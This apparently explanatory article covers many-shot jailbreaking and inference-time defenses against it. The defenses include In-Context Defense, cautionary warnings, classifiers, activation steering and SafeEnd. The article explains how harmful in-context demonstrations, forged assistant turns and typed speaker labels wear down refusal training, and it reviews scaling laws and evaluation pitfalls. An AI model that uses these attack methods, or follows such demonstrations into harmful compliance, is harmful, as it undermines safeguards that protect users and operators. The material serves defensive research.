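# Inference-Time Defenses Against Harmful In-Context Demonstrations

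## What are harmful in-context demonstrations, and what can be done without retraining the model?

A large language model continues a prompt, the input text that contains instructions, earlier conversation and the latest request. When the prompt includes worked examples of a task, the model tends to follow their pattern. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) describe a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next word into French without being instructed to. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or behavior from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). Each example, a request together with a response to it, is a demonstration, or shot. In-context learning is very useful because it lets people get a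 particular format or labeling scheme from a model without training it.

Developers of chat models also train them to refuse certain requests. They fine-tune the model on sample conversations in which the assistant declines, and they use reinforcement learning to reward acceptable replies and penalize the rest. Both steps change the weights, and they mostly work against a single plain request. A harmful demonstration shows an assistant complying with a request it should refuse, so in-context learning works against that training.

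Insults are a good stand-in for dangerous output. A model trained never to insult its users can still be led to do so by a prompt that contains a series of ordinary questions, each followed by a rude answer from an "assistant", and ends with one more ordinary question. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, and changed only the prompt between runs, not the weights. Two other language models graded about 98% of the answers as appropriate when the prompt had no rude examples, 58% when it had four, and 3 or 4% when it had 48.

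### How the attack grows with the number of examples

Using a few harmful demonstrations was a known trick before anyone tried hundreds, because hundreds did not fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the company's research, reports that a typical window held about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at the start of 2023, and that some held a million or more a year later. The research paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, tested what an attacker could do with the extra room. Five demonstrations, or shots, had no effect on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, but 256 worked consistently on tasks that ranged from insulting users to producing violent and deceitful content. For one set of prompts, the rate of harmful answers had not leveled off at nearly 70,000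 tokens. This kind of prompt is called a many-shot attack, and its last request, the one the attacker wants answered, is called the target request.

For a defender the more valuable finding is the shape of the curve. Besides counting successes, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to given harmful answers, a quantity that moves even while the success rate still sits at zero. Averaged over many target requests, it followed a power law in the number of shots n:

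−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer. The attacker wants to lower it, because a lower value means a harmful answer is more likely. C sets how high the curve starts. If K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line whose height at one shot is log C, which is why researchers call it the intercept. Anil and colleagues treat it as a measure of how likely a harmful answer is with no demonstrations, although the formula has no value at n = 0. The exponent α is the steepness of the line, or how quickly the model learns from the examples. K is the curve's floor, and if it is above zero, it limits how probable a harmful answer can become, however many shots the attacker uses.

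To see why the difference between C and α matters so much, take K = 0 and suppose the attack works once the left side falls to some level L. Then C·n^(−α) = L, so the attacker needs n = (C/L)^(1/α) shots. A defense that doubles C multiplies that number by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α = 0.5 and 16 when α = 0.25. An attack that took 64 shots would then take 256 or 1,024, respectively.

That helps the defender when the context window is short, but it may not when the window is long. Ackerman and Panickssery put 256 shots at about 32,000 tokens. At that rate, 1,024 shots would take about 128,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of a million-token window, so the attacker can get the same result with a longer prompt. Only a lower exponent or a higher floor changes the outcome for prompts of any length, and Anil and colleagues use this as their criterion for a real solution. They say a higher intercept might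 be enough for a model with a limited window, but that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining the many-shot prompt with other jailbreak techniques.

Making a model worse at copying its context could defend against harmful demonstrations, but it might also make the model less useful. Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and commonsense questions. They also found that larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have larger exponents, as one would expect if better in-context learners are easier to manipulate with harmful examples. These findings don't prove that the attack and the useful ability share a mechanism. If they do, any defense that weakens in-context learning across the board will also weaken it for a user who provides 200 honest examples. Shortening the context window would stop the attack, but it would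 also prevent everyone from using long documents.

### Why training the weights did not settle the matter

Refusal training that includes many-shot attacks "merely delayed" the jailbreak, according to Anthropic's summary. Anil and colleagues first found that ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but left the exponent unchanged. They then fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to attacks of up to ten shots and tested it on attacks of up to 30, and they ran a similar experiment with reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model. The intercept rose again, but the exponent barely moved and K did not shift significantly.

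Two later results suggest the opposite. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that fine-tuning its models on examples of safe behavior in the presence of unsafe demonstrations effectively neutralized even 256-shot attacks, with little or no increase in needless refusals. Meta used internal benchmarks and acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers. The published results focus on the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

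Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of many-shot attacks that end in a proper answer, normal conversations and some harmless pattern-completion tasks. On the insult test, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, meaning that extra rude examples no longer helped the attack. At 48 shots, judges rated 97 to 100% of the answers appropriate. On one set of harmful questions, however, the slope stayed negative after fine-tuning, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would begin to succeed again at around 256 shots.

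Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their disagreement with Anil and colleagues to their training set, which included attacks written with made-up speaker labels as well as the standard ones. Without the made-up labels, they say, the model did not generalize beyond what it had been trained on. The number of shots used in training and testing may matter as much. Their training prompts ran to 49 shots for harmful questions and 65 for insults, and their tests stopped at 48. Anil and colleagues trained on ten shots and tested on 30, so only they measured the slope beyond the range covered in training. A flat line up to 48 shots is good evidence for that range but much weaker evidence about 500 shots, and Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the slope might turn down again in prompts longer than the 8,192 tokens they allowed.

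Models in current use remain vulnerable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, attacked several models with no added defense and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful target requests that receive a harmful answer. The ASR peaked at 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which belongs to the family Meta had described as protected. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 22.0% at 32 shots to 39.5% at 256. The shot counts for these two models are uncertain, because the paper's main table gives the same 63.5% and 39.5% for 32 shots. Larger models did much better, with ASRs at 256 shots of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Model size may partly explain the gap between Meta's claim and the Llama result, since Meta's report notes that 8-billion-parameter models need a larger proportion of safety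 data than 70-billion-parameter models to reach comparable safety. Newer models are vulnerable too. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, raised the ASR on GPT-5.4 from 10.8% to 46.9% with only 12 harmful demonstrations.

Even if better training eventually flattens the curve, most organizations that deploy a language model cannot do that training, because they rent access to someone else's model and cannot change its weights. They can, however, control the text that goes into the model.

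### Who writes which part of the prompt

Special markers divide a chat model's prompt into system, user, and assistant text. System text contains standing instructions from the operator, the business or developer that built a product on the model. User text is what the person types, and assistant text is the model's earlier replies. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that the model learns in training to treat system text as authoritative, to treat assistant text as a record of its own good behavior, and to expect almost anything from users. This gives a forged assistant turn an advantage over a forged user turn, because it presents the bad behavior as the model's own past conduct.

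Whether an attacker can forge an assistant turn depends on how they reach the model. In a consumer chat application, the company's software records the assistant's turns, and the user can write only in the user's turn. Anil and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let people insert invented dialogue history, so the basic form of their attack required an API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, explains that the caller sends the full conversation with each request and that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. This lets developers resume a saved conversation or show the model the style of reply their product needs, but it also lets anyone with an API key write every word in all three roles.

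Someone who can only use a chat box can still paste a transcript into the user's turn, with typed speaker labels in place of the real markers. The fake turns are less convincing, but the attack is not obviously weaker. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels in their insult test, the intercept changed but the slope stayed about the same, so a long enough prompt would still succeed.

Who can defend the model depends on who the attacker is. If the attacker is a user of an operator's product, both the operator and the company hosting the model can intervene. If the attacker is the API customer, the attacker is also the operator, so any protection the operator was supposed to add will be missing and only the host can intervene. A defense in the operator's system prompt can therefore only stop attacks by the product's users, however well it performs in the laboratory.

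### Where a defense can act

Inference-time defenses work while the model is in use, without changing its weights. Each family of these defenses acts at a different point in the software between the user and the model.

Detection and rewriting usually happen before the model reads the prompt, though some classifiers run while the main model is already answering. An input classifier, which can be a separate model or a small probe, scores the prompt for harm, and the software then blocks the prompt or lets it through. Rewriting keeps the request but changes its form. Ackerman and Panickssery, for example, tested removing the role markers from user text. When a classifier blocks a prompt, the power law no longer matters, because the model never answers, however strongly 256 examples would have influenced it. This defense depends on the classifier recognizing harmful prompts, and it sometimes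 mistakenly blocks people whose honest prompts look similar.

A defender can add refusal examples to the prompt, which are demonstrations of the assistant declining a harmful request. In-Context Defense (ICD), which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, places several of them before the user's prompt. It uses in-context learning against the attack by giving the model good examples to imitate. The obvious worry is that the attacker's hundreds of examples will outweigh the defender's handful.

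Written warnings also go into the prompt, but as instructions. Anil and colleagues tested one version, Cautionary Warning Defense (CWD), which places text before and after the user's prompt cautioning the model against being jailbroken. A warning does not have to outnumber the harmful demonstrations, but it must be somewhere the model gives it authority, which depends partly on the interface. On its recent Claude models, Anthropic lets a developer add a system message after a user's turn, with the same authority as the instructions at the top, so an operator can put trusted text between a long user prompt and the model's answer.

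These families of defenses are easy to combine. For example, gating applies a defense only to prompts that a detector has scored as risky, so that a refusal example or a warning is not added to every harmless request.

Activation steering, another defense that doesn't require retraining, adds a chosen vector to the model's internal signals as it runs to push its behavior in some direction. It requires access to those internals, which API customers don't have, and it has worked poorly against harmful demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery tried several vectors at many layers and strengths. The steering was either too weak to stop the attack or disrupted the model's normal use of its context as well.

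### How to tell whether a defense works

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways of computing attack success rate: averaging over all attempts at each harmful request, counting a request as lost if any of N attempts succeeds, and counting it as lost if any of several attack variants succeeds. This choice can affect the reported rate much more than a defense does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the example of p = 0.01, which gives 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. The same defended model could therefore appear nearly secure or mostly broken, depending on how the rate is computed.

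The measured ASR also depends on the judge. Anil and colleagues used a classifier that detects refusals, while Chen and colleagues used LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier from Meta. Ackerman and Panickssery used two general-purpose models. In one version of their insult test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 27% of the answers as appropriate, while GPT-4 Turbo rated 46% of the same answers as appropriate. The requests can also be at fault, since a model that answers a permissible question has not been jailbroken. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes an earlier evaluation, which reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for using test prompts that did not represent requests a model ought to refuse. A fall in ASR is therefore most meaningful when the same team has measured it with and without the defense, using the same requests and the same judge.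 Absolute rates from different papers are only loosely comparable.

A low ASR is also easy to achieve, since a model that refuses everything scores zero. Evaluations therefore need to measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* measures it with borderline prompts, which are close to harmful but deserve an answer, such as one asking how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. It has no such set for many-shot prompts and so gives no over-refusal figure for them. This omission matters because a many-shot defense is most likely to hurt people who fill their prompts with legitimate examples, and a test made of short borderline questions does not include prompts like theirs.

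Utility is the model's score on ordinary tasks with the defense, compared with its score without it. Chen and colleagues, for instance, tested school mathematics, expert knowledge, general conversation and long documents. Few of these tests depend on learning from examples. Ackerman and Panickssery included one that depends entirely on it. The prompt gives up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a string of the words "evens" and "odds", and the model has to work out the rule without explanation. A defense that damaged in-context learning would lower the score on this test even if scores on ordinary questions held steady.

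Finally, results depend on what the attacker knows. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, while an adaptive test lets the attacker study the defense and design attacks against it. The two are easy to confuse because some attacks used in static tests also adjust to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues included two such multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, but both were published before the defense they were testing. An attacker who knows about a defense can still use the old attacks, so the ASR from a static test is a lower bound on what a well-informed attacker could achieve.

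## How can a few examples of refusal offset examples of compliance?

In-Context Defense may have only a handful of refusals to counter hundreds of harmful demonstrations. In its first tests, a single refusal often cut attack success sharply, but most of those attacks contained no demonstrations, and the defense did much worse when the attacker also used them. A short probability argument explains part of this pattern and gives a rough estimate of how many refusal examples a defender would need.

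### The procedure and its first tests

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, introduced the defense alongside an attack that uses up to 20 harmful demonstrations, a forerunner of the many-shot attack. The defender does the following:

1. Collect a few harmful requests, for example from a public safety benchmark.
2. Send each one, with no jailbreak attached, to a model that has had refusal training, and record the refusal.
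3. Place these pairs before every user prompt, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a tutorial on making a bomb, the assistant apologizes and declines, and the real user's message comes next. The defender prepares such request-and-refusal pairs only once, since the same ones are used for every user and request, and doesn't have to change the system prompt.

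Wei and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models of about seven billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen) and on GPT-4. The target requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 harmful requests. To decide whether an attack had succeeded, they searched each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and checked it with a language model trained to judge harm. People settled the cases where the two methods disagreed.

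The four attacks in the main tests each rewrite a single request or add text to it. One adds an odd-looking suffix that an algorithm has optimized on other models, in the hope that it also works on the target model. In another, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rephrases the request. The other two optimize a suffix (GCG) or a prefix (AutoDAN) directly on the target model with the refusal examples already in place, so they are adaptive tests. Each cell below gives the ASR in percent with zero, one, and two refusal examples, in that order.

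| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | 60 → 12 → 4 | 21 → 0 → 0 | 35 → 22 → 21 | 1 → 0 → 0 |
| PAIR | 59 → 51 → 48 | 26 → 16 → 2 | 43 → 14 → 12 | 20 → 8 → 2 |
| GCG suffix, adaptive | 95 → 81 → 75 | 38 → 26 → 20 | 63 → 38 → 24 | not tested |
| AutoDAN prefix, adaptive | 91 → 86 → 81 | 54 → 36 → 27 | 55 → 47 → 23 | not tested |

In the best-known result, a single refusal example lowered the success rate of transferred suffixes against Llama-2 from 21% to 0%. Two examples produced a larger drop for Vicuna, from 60% to 4%, but the same two barely protected it against PAIR. Against the adaptive GCG attack, they lowered the average success rate over three models only from 65% to 40%. The refusal examples also came from the same benchmark as the target requests, which probably makes the defense look more effective than it is, since a real attacker's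 requests may look less like the defender's examples.

Ordinary performance hardly changed. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna went from 70.3 to 69.8 with two refusal examples and GPT-4 from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended conversation out of ten, Vicuna fell from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4 rose from 8.89 to 9.24. Responses took at most 2% longer. Wei and colleagues conclude that ICD, unlike a filter, avoids the problem of wrongly rejected prompts. Their evidence does not establish this, because neither benchmark measures over-refusal, the most likely side effect of priming a model with refusals.

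The test most relevant to harmful demonstrations was small and used only Vicuna. The prompt placed the defender's refusals before the attacker's demonstrations. Without a defense, one, five and ten harmful demonstrations gave ASRs of 8%, 45% and 87%. Two refusal examples lowered these to 1%, 36% and 56%. The defense nearly eliminated the one-shot attack, but more than half of the ten-shot attacks still succeeded.

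### Two modes and a prior

To explain why so few examples can matter, Wei and colleagues treat the model as a mixture of two modes. In the harmful mode it complies with harmful requests, and in the safe mode it declines them. If P_H and P_S are the probabilities that the two modes assign to a piece of text, the model's own probability is

P = λ·P_H + (1 − λ)·P_S

where λ, the prior, is the weight on the harmful mode before the model has read anything. Refusal training makes λ small but not zero. The examples in a prompt then work as evidence about which mode is in play. A transcript full of compliance is much more probable under the harmful mode, so by Bayes' rule the weight moves there, and a transcript of refusals moves it back.

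The theorem rests on three assumptions. First, any given request must be equally likely under both modes, so that only the answers provide evidence about which mode is active. Second, within a mode, the answer to the current request must not depend on earlier conversation. Third, the harmful mode's preferred answer must be at least e^Δ times as probable under the harmful mode as under the safe mode, and the safe mode's preferred answer must be at least e^Δ times as probable under the safe mode as under the harmful mode. Δ therefore measures how much evidence one example provides about which mode is active.

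Suppose each response has a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and call the expected score the risk. Theorem 4.5 says that, for any tolerance ε, the following numbers of examples are sufficient:

harmful demonstrations: k ≥ (1/Δ)·[ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)]

refusal examples: k ≥ (1/Δ)·[ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

The first number of harmful demonstrations brings the risk within ε of the harmful mode's risk, and the second number of refusals brings it within ε of the safe mode's. Under the assumptions, the requests cancel out and each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the mode it matches by at least e^Δ, so k examples multiply them by at least e^(kΔ). The remaining gap in risk is then at most 2e^(−kΔ)/λ for harmful demonstrations and 2e^(−kΔ)/(1 − λ) for refusals. Setting the gap equal to ε and solving for k gives the theorem.

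With λ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 1, the attacker's sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.29, which rounds up to 9 harmful demonstrations. The defender's is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70, which rounds up to 4 refusal examples. The difference comes entirely from the prior, because the attacker has to overcome the model's training and the defender doesn't. The formula also suggests why further refusal training gives limited protection. If λ falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the attacker needs only 13 demonstrations instead of 9.

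Wei and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why one or two refusals sufficed in their tests while the attack needed more examples, but the theorem doesn't really support that explanation. Its second half describes a prompt that contains refusals and a harmful request but no attack, whereas a defender wants to know how many refusals it takes to undo an attack already in the prompt. A model with λ = 0.01 that receives a harmful request without an attack is in the harmful mode only 1% of the time, so its risk is already within 0.01 of the safe mode's. This is well inside the tolerance of 0.05 without any of the four refusal examples.

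### When a prompt contains both kinds of example

Zhang and colleagues extend the two-mode account to mixed prompts. The natural unit is the log-odds, the logarithm of the harmful mode's probability divided by the safe mode's, because evidence that multiplies odds simply adds in log-odds. With h harmful demonstrations, each worth a on average, and r refusal examples, each worth b, the result is

log-odds of the harmful mode = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + a·h − b·r

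A log-odds of zero means even chances. In general, a log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid as L changes.

If λ stays at 0.01 and each example of either kind shifts the log-odds of the harmful mode by 0.5, the prior contributes −4.6. Ten harmful demonstrations add 5, which brings the total to 0.4 and the probability of the harmful mode to about 60%. Five refusal examples then subtract 2.5, and the probability falls to about 11%. The defender needs only half as many examples as the attacker here because the prior already offsets most of the effect of the harmful demonstrations.

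These values are fairly close to what Wei and colleagues measured on Vicuna. Vicuna's ASR was 1% with no attack. If we treat the ASR as the probability of the harmful mode, the rise from 8% with one harmful demonstration to 87% with ten is an increase of 4.3 in log-odds, or 0.48 for each of the nine added demonstrations.

A few refusals are not enough to offset a many-shot attack. With 205 harmful demonstrations, the attacker has 102.5 units of evidence and the prior offsets only 4.6, so the defender needs about 196 refusal examples to reach even odds. If each were about 125 tokens long, the average implied by Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate for harmful demonstrations, they would add about 24,500 tokens to every prompt. Each further demonstration from the attacker would require another refusal.

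Some independent evidence supports the account. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a closely related formula to the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The results indicated that alignment training had lowered the prior on harmful behavior without making it harder to learn from examples. In the notation above, training changed λ but not *a*. Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to some of their attack results and used it to predict the ASR in others, with a typical error of 3 to 4 percentage points. They also grouped the internal activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, into clusters and found that two clusters described the data better than one, three or four. This last result is weaker than it looks, because the prompts themselves differed and the statistic doesn't identify one cluster as safe and the other as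 harmful.

Even in short prompts, the second refusal example had less effect than the first, so the assumption that each refusal has a fixed value fits poorly. In the Vicuna test with ten harmful demonstrations, the first refusal example lowered the ASR from 87% to 59%, or 1.5 units of log-odds. The second lowered it to 56%, or only 0.1 units. The second also had less effect than the first with one or five harmful demonstrations. Extrapolating from the first example would greatly overestimate the effect of the next ten.

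Refusals and harmful demonstrations also don't have equal effects. Zhang and colleagues tested eight-example prompts with different proportions of harmful and benign demonstrations, where benign ones show safe behavior, such as a refusal. On text attacks against Qwen3-VL-8B, four harmful demonstrations raised the ASR from 21.5% to 43.5%, and adding four benign ones lowered it to 38.5%. Each harmful example therefore raised the log-odds of success by about 0.26, while each benign one lowered them by about 0.05. On GPT-5.4, the four benign examples made almost no difference: the ASR was 29.2% without them and 28.6% with them. These figures come from separate runs, so small differences mean little, but a model in which b equals a would have predicted a return to the starting rate.

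Zhang and colleagues also ran ICD as a baseline, using five examples with refusal-style answers against eight harmful demonstrations. Under image attacks, it lowered the ASR by 10 to 15 percentage points on five open-weight models, for instance from 57.7% to 43.0% on Qwen3-VL-8B. This reduction is much smaller than the fall to zero that Wei and colleagues reported for Llama-2. In these tests, the attacker had also optimized the target request, so the refusals had to counter that as well as the demonstrations.

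### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tested ICD at the attack lengths where the two-mode account predicts it will work worst. They picked 256 harmful questions from Anthropic's collection of malicious requests and attacked Claude 2.0 with 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations. For the defense, they took 20 other harmful questions, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals, checked them by hand, and placed the same 20 question-refusal pairs before every attack.

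Refusal examples lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 54% when the attack used 205 harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues describe the reduction as minor at every attack length they tried. A written warning lowered the rate to 2%. They acknowledge that more refusal examples might help against longer attacks, but consider a defense that has to grow with the attack impractical.

Anil and colleagues attribute these percentages to the deception category in the main text, but in the appendix they describe 256 questions from all the categories of harm. Both descriptions remain in the NeurIPS version. If the percentages cover all 256 questions, the seven-point difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, treating the two conditions as independent samples. If they cover only deception, and a quarter of the questions concerned deception, the standard error would be nearly 9 points.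 Both conditions used the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise than this, but the paper reports no error bars. The reduction appeared at every length, which is better evidence of a small real effect than the two percentages are.

The log-odds model correctly predicts that 20 refusals are far too few, since they subtract only 10 units from a total of about 98. It fits the measured rates of harmful answers less well. It puts the probability of the harmful mode at essentially 100% with or without the defense, but the measured rates were 61% without it and 54% with it. Zhang and colleagues' full version can account for the 61%, since it lets the harmful mode produce a harmful answer only some of the time, but it then predicts 61% with the defense as well.

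The same values of λ, a and b predict that 20 refusals should keep the probability of the harmful mode below 50% until the attacker has about 29 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues saw only a minor reduction in that range too. This mismatch is less informative, because short attacks seldom worked on Claude 2.0, so the defense had little to reduce.

### Where the account breaks down

The most serious problem is the shape of the curve. If every demonstration adds the same evidence, the harmful mode's probability approaches 1 very quickly once it passes one half. With the numbers used above, its negative log-probability is 0.51 at 10 demonstrations, 0.0045 at 20 and about 0.0000002 at 40. Anil and colleagues measured a power law instead. A power law with an exponent of 0.5 that starts from the same 0.51 falls only to 0.36 at 20 and 0.26 at 40. The clearest evidence comes from their questions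 about malevolent personality traits, which the model answers with a single yes or no, so the wording of a long answer can't affect the measurement. On these questions, the results for all five models they tested followed a straight line on logarithmic axes, given enough demonstrations.

This difference matters to the defender because it changes how much evidence a long attack contains. When the negative log-probability is small and follows C·n^(−α), the log-odds are approximately α·ln n − ln C, so the attacker's evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Doubling the length of a long attack adds about 0.35 units to the log-odds when α is 0.5, compared with dozens under the linear model. If this is right, the estimate of 196 refusal examples is based on far too much weight for the later demonstrations. A few refusals still may not be enough, since their value presumably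 diminishes as well, as it did on Vicuna.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues keep the two competing hypotheses but make the log-odds grow with the number of examples raised to a power below one, so evidence accumulates more slowly than examples do. They fitted this model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's yes-or-no answers for five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, in prompts of up to 128 examples. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities on held-out data. Those data covered different strengths of activation steering, so the result provides little evidence about the model's accuracy on prompts much longer than those in the fit.

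To see roughly what this repair does for a defender, suppose evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, counted separately for harmful demonstrations and refusals, and ten examples are still worth 5 units. Then 205 harmful demonstrations are worth 22.6 units instead of 102.5, and even odds require 131 refusal examples instead of 196. Bigelow and colleagues did not study mixed prompts, and the square root is only an illustration. Still, slower accumulation alone leaves the number higher than a developer would want to add to every prompt.

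Goodness of fit may not show which curve is right. Arora and colleagues compared a Bayesian formula, in which each example adds the same amount of evidence, with the power law on small models they had trained from scratch on synthetic data. When fitted to the whole curve, the two had almost the same error. When fitted to the first 5% of the points and used to predict the rest, the Bayesian formula did better, with a normalized error of 0.049 against 0.062. But the training data were a mixture of five random processes, and the Bayesian formula assumes such a mixture. The errors were also computed on probabilities, not their logarithms. On that scale 0.99 and 0.9999 are nearly identical, although the two curves disagree most in that region.

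A different mechanism might explain both the power law and the weak effect of 20 refusals. Anil and colleagues describe a toy model in which one attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier text, outputs a weighted average of what it finds in the examples. As examples accumulate, the average approaches its limit at a rate that follows a power law. The researchers didn't apply this model to mixed prompts, but an average depends more on the proportion of refusals than on their number. Since 20 refusals among 225 examples make up 9%, a small reduction is about what one would expect. The Vicuna results fit this explanation less well, because two refusals among twelve examples, or 17%, reduced the ASR from 87% to 56%.

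Two modes may also be too few. If there were a single harmful mode, a harmful demonstration on any topic would be evidence for it. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations taken only from the discrimination category failed to elicit deceptive content, while a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as demonstrations of deception itself. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a penalty for each pair of similar demonstrations. That may be adequate for the 12 or fewer examples they use, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of demonstrations, and 205 demonstrations form 20,910 pairs. With an average penalty of 0.005 per pair, the total would exceed all the evidence from the demonstrations, and a longer attack would be weaker than a short one, contrary to what Anil and colleagues measured.

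Finally, the account ignores the order of the examples. Bayes' rule doesn't require this, since in its exact form the evidence from each example depends on the examples before it. Order stops mattering when Zhang and colleagues replace those terms with the averages a and b, because the sum is then the same in any order. To support this simplification, they spread the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation and found that the ASR still rose with their number. That experiment varied how the examples were divided among turns, not whether the refusals came before or after the harmful demonstrations. Their defense, which inserts examples only when a detector flags a prompt as risky, puts them after the user's material and immediately before the target request. Wei and colleagues had put theirs at the start, and suggested that the end might be worth trying against harmful demonstrations.

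## Does it matter where refusal examples are placed and how they are chosen?

In tests by Chen and colleagues, one refusal example had almost no effect at the start of a many-shot prompt but stopped nearly every attack when placed at the end. Their method, SafeEnd, adds the same example after the target request in every prompt, so the model reads it last before answering. In the example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The reported protection is far stronger than ICD's, but the paper doesn't show how the finished prompt ends, so it is unclear why the attacks fail.

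### One refusal in three positions

The position test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requests from the HarmBench and AdvBench benchmarks. The attacks were a 32-shot attack and Crescendo, which escalates gradually over several turns of conversation. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Refusal example | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
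|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| At the start | 58.0 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| In the middle of the attack | 42.5 | 51.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 |
| After the target request | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the log-odds scale from the previous section, the same example had an effect of about 0.2 units at the start of the HarmBench many-shot prompt, 0.9 in the middle and 3.7 at the end.

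The main comparison covered four models and added two attacks, X-Teaming and a strengthened many-shot attack called PANDAS. Chen and colleagues report that SafeEnd lowered the average ASR on Llama from 76.7% to 2.8%, although the eight figures in their table average 2.3%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average fell from 45.2% to 1.9%. ICD lowered the same averages only to 66.5% and 38.6%. Many-shot attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only about 10% of the time with no defense, and SafeEnd reduced that to 4 to 5%.

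SafeEnd remained effective against longer attacks. Between 32 and 256 shots, the ASR with SafeEnd never rose above 4.2% on Llama, 3.5% on Qwen, 2.5% on DeepSeek-V3 or 2.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If these figures hold up, SafeEnd, unlike ICD, doesn't need more refusal examples as the attack gets longer.

### Harmful demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defense as a kind of temporary training. On their account, harmful demonstrations change a model as fine-tuning on them would, but only for that prompt, and a refusal example acts as a training step in the opposite direction.

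One study recorded a model's internal activations at the last token of a fixed harmful request, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations, and plotted them on two axes fitted beforehand to harmful and harmless prompts presented alone. After one demonstration, the request lay among the harmful prompts, in the region where the model refuses. After 16, it lay among the harmless ones, and the points for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations fell in order between them. The same shift occurred in both Llama and Qwen.

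The plot is good evidence that harmful demonstrations change how the model represents the request. However, it stops at 16 shots, while the attack tests begin at 32. It also has no comparison with 16 harmless demonstrations, which would show how much of the drift comes from the length and format of the prompt. Most importantly, it has no points for prompts with the refusal example added, so Chen and colleagues only infer that SafeEnd moves the request back into the refusal region.

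The rest of the account relies on a theorem from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. A transformer block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier text, followed by a small network whose first step multiplies by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output for some token without the earlier text, and a + d its output with it. Now define

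ΔW = (W·d)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Then (W + ΔW)·a = W·a + W·d = W·(a + d). The block therefore gives the same output whether it processes the context with its original weights or runs without the context using the altered weights. This equality is exact, and a version with extra terms covers full-sized networks.

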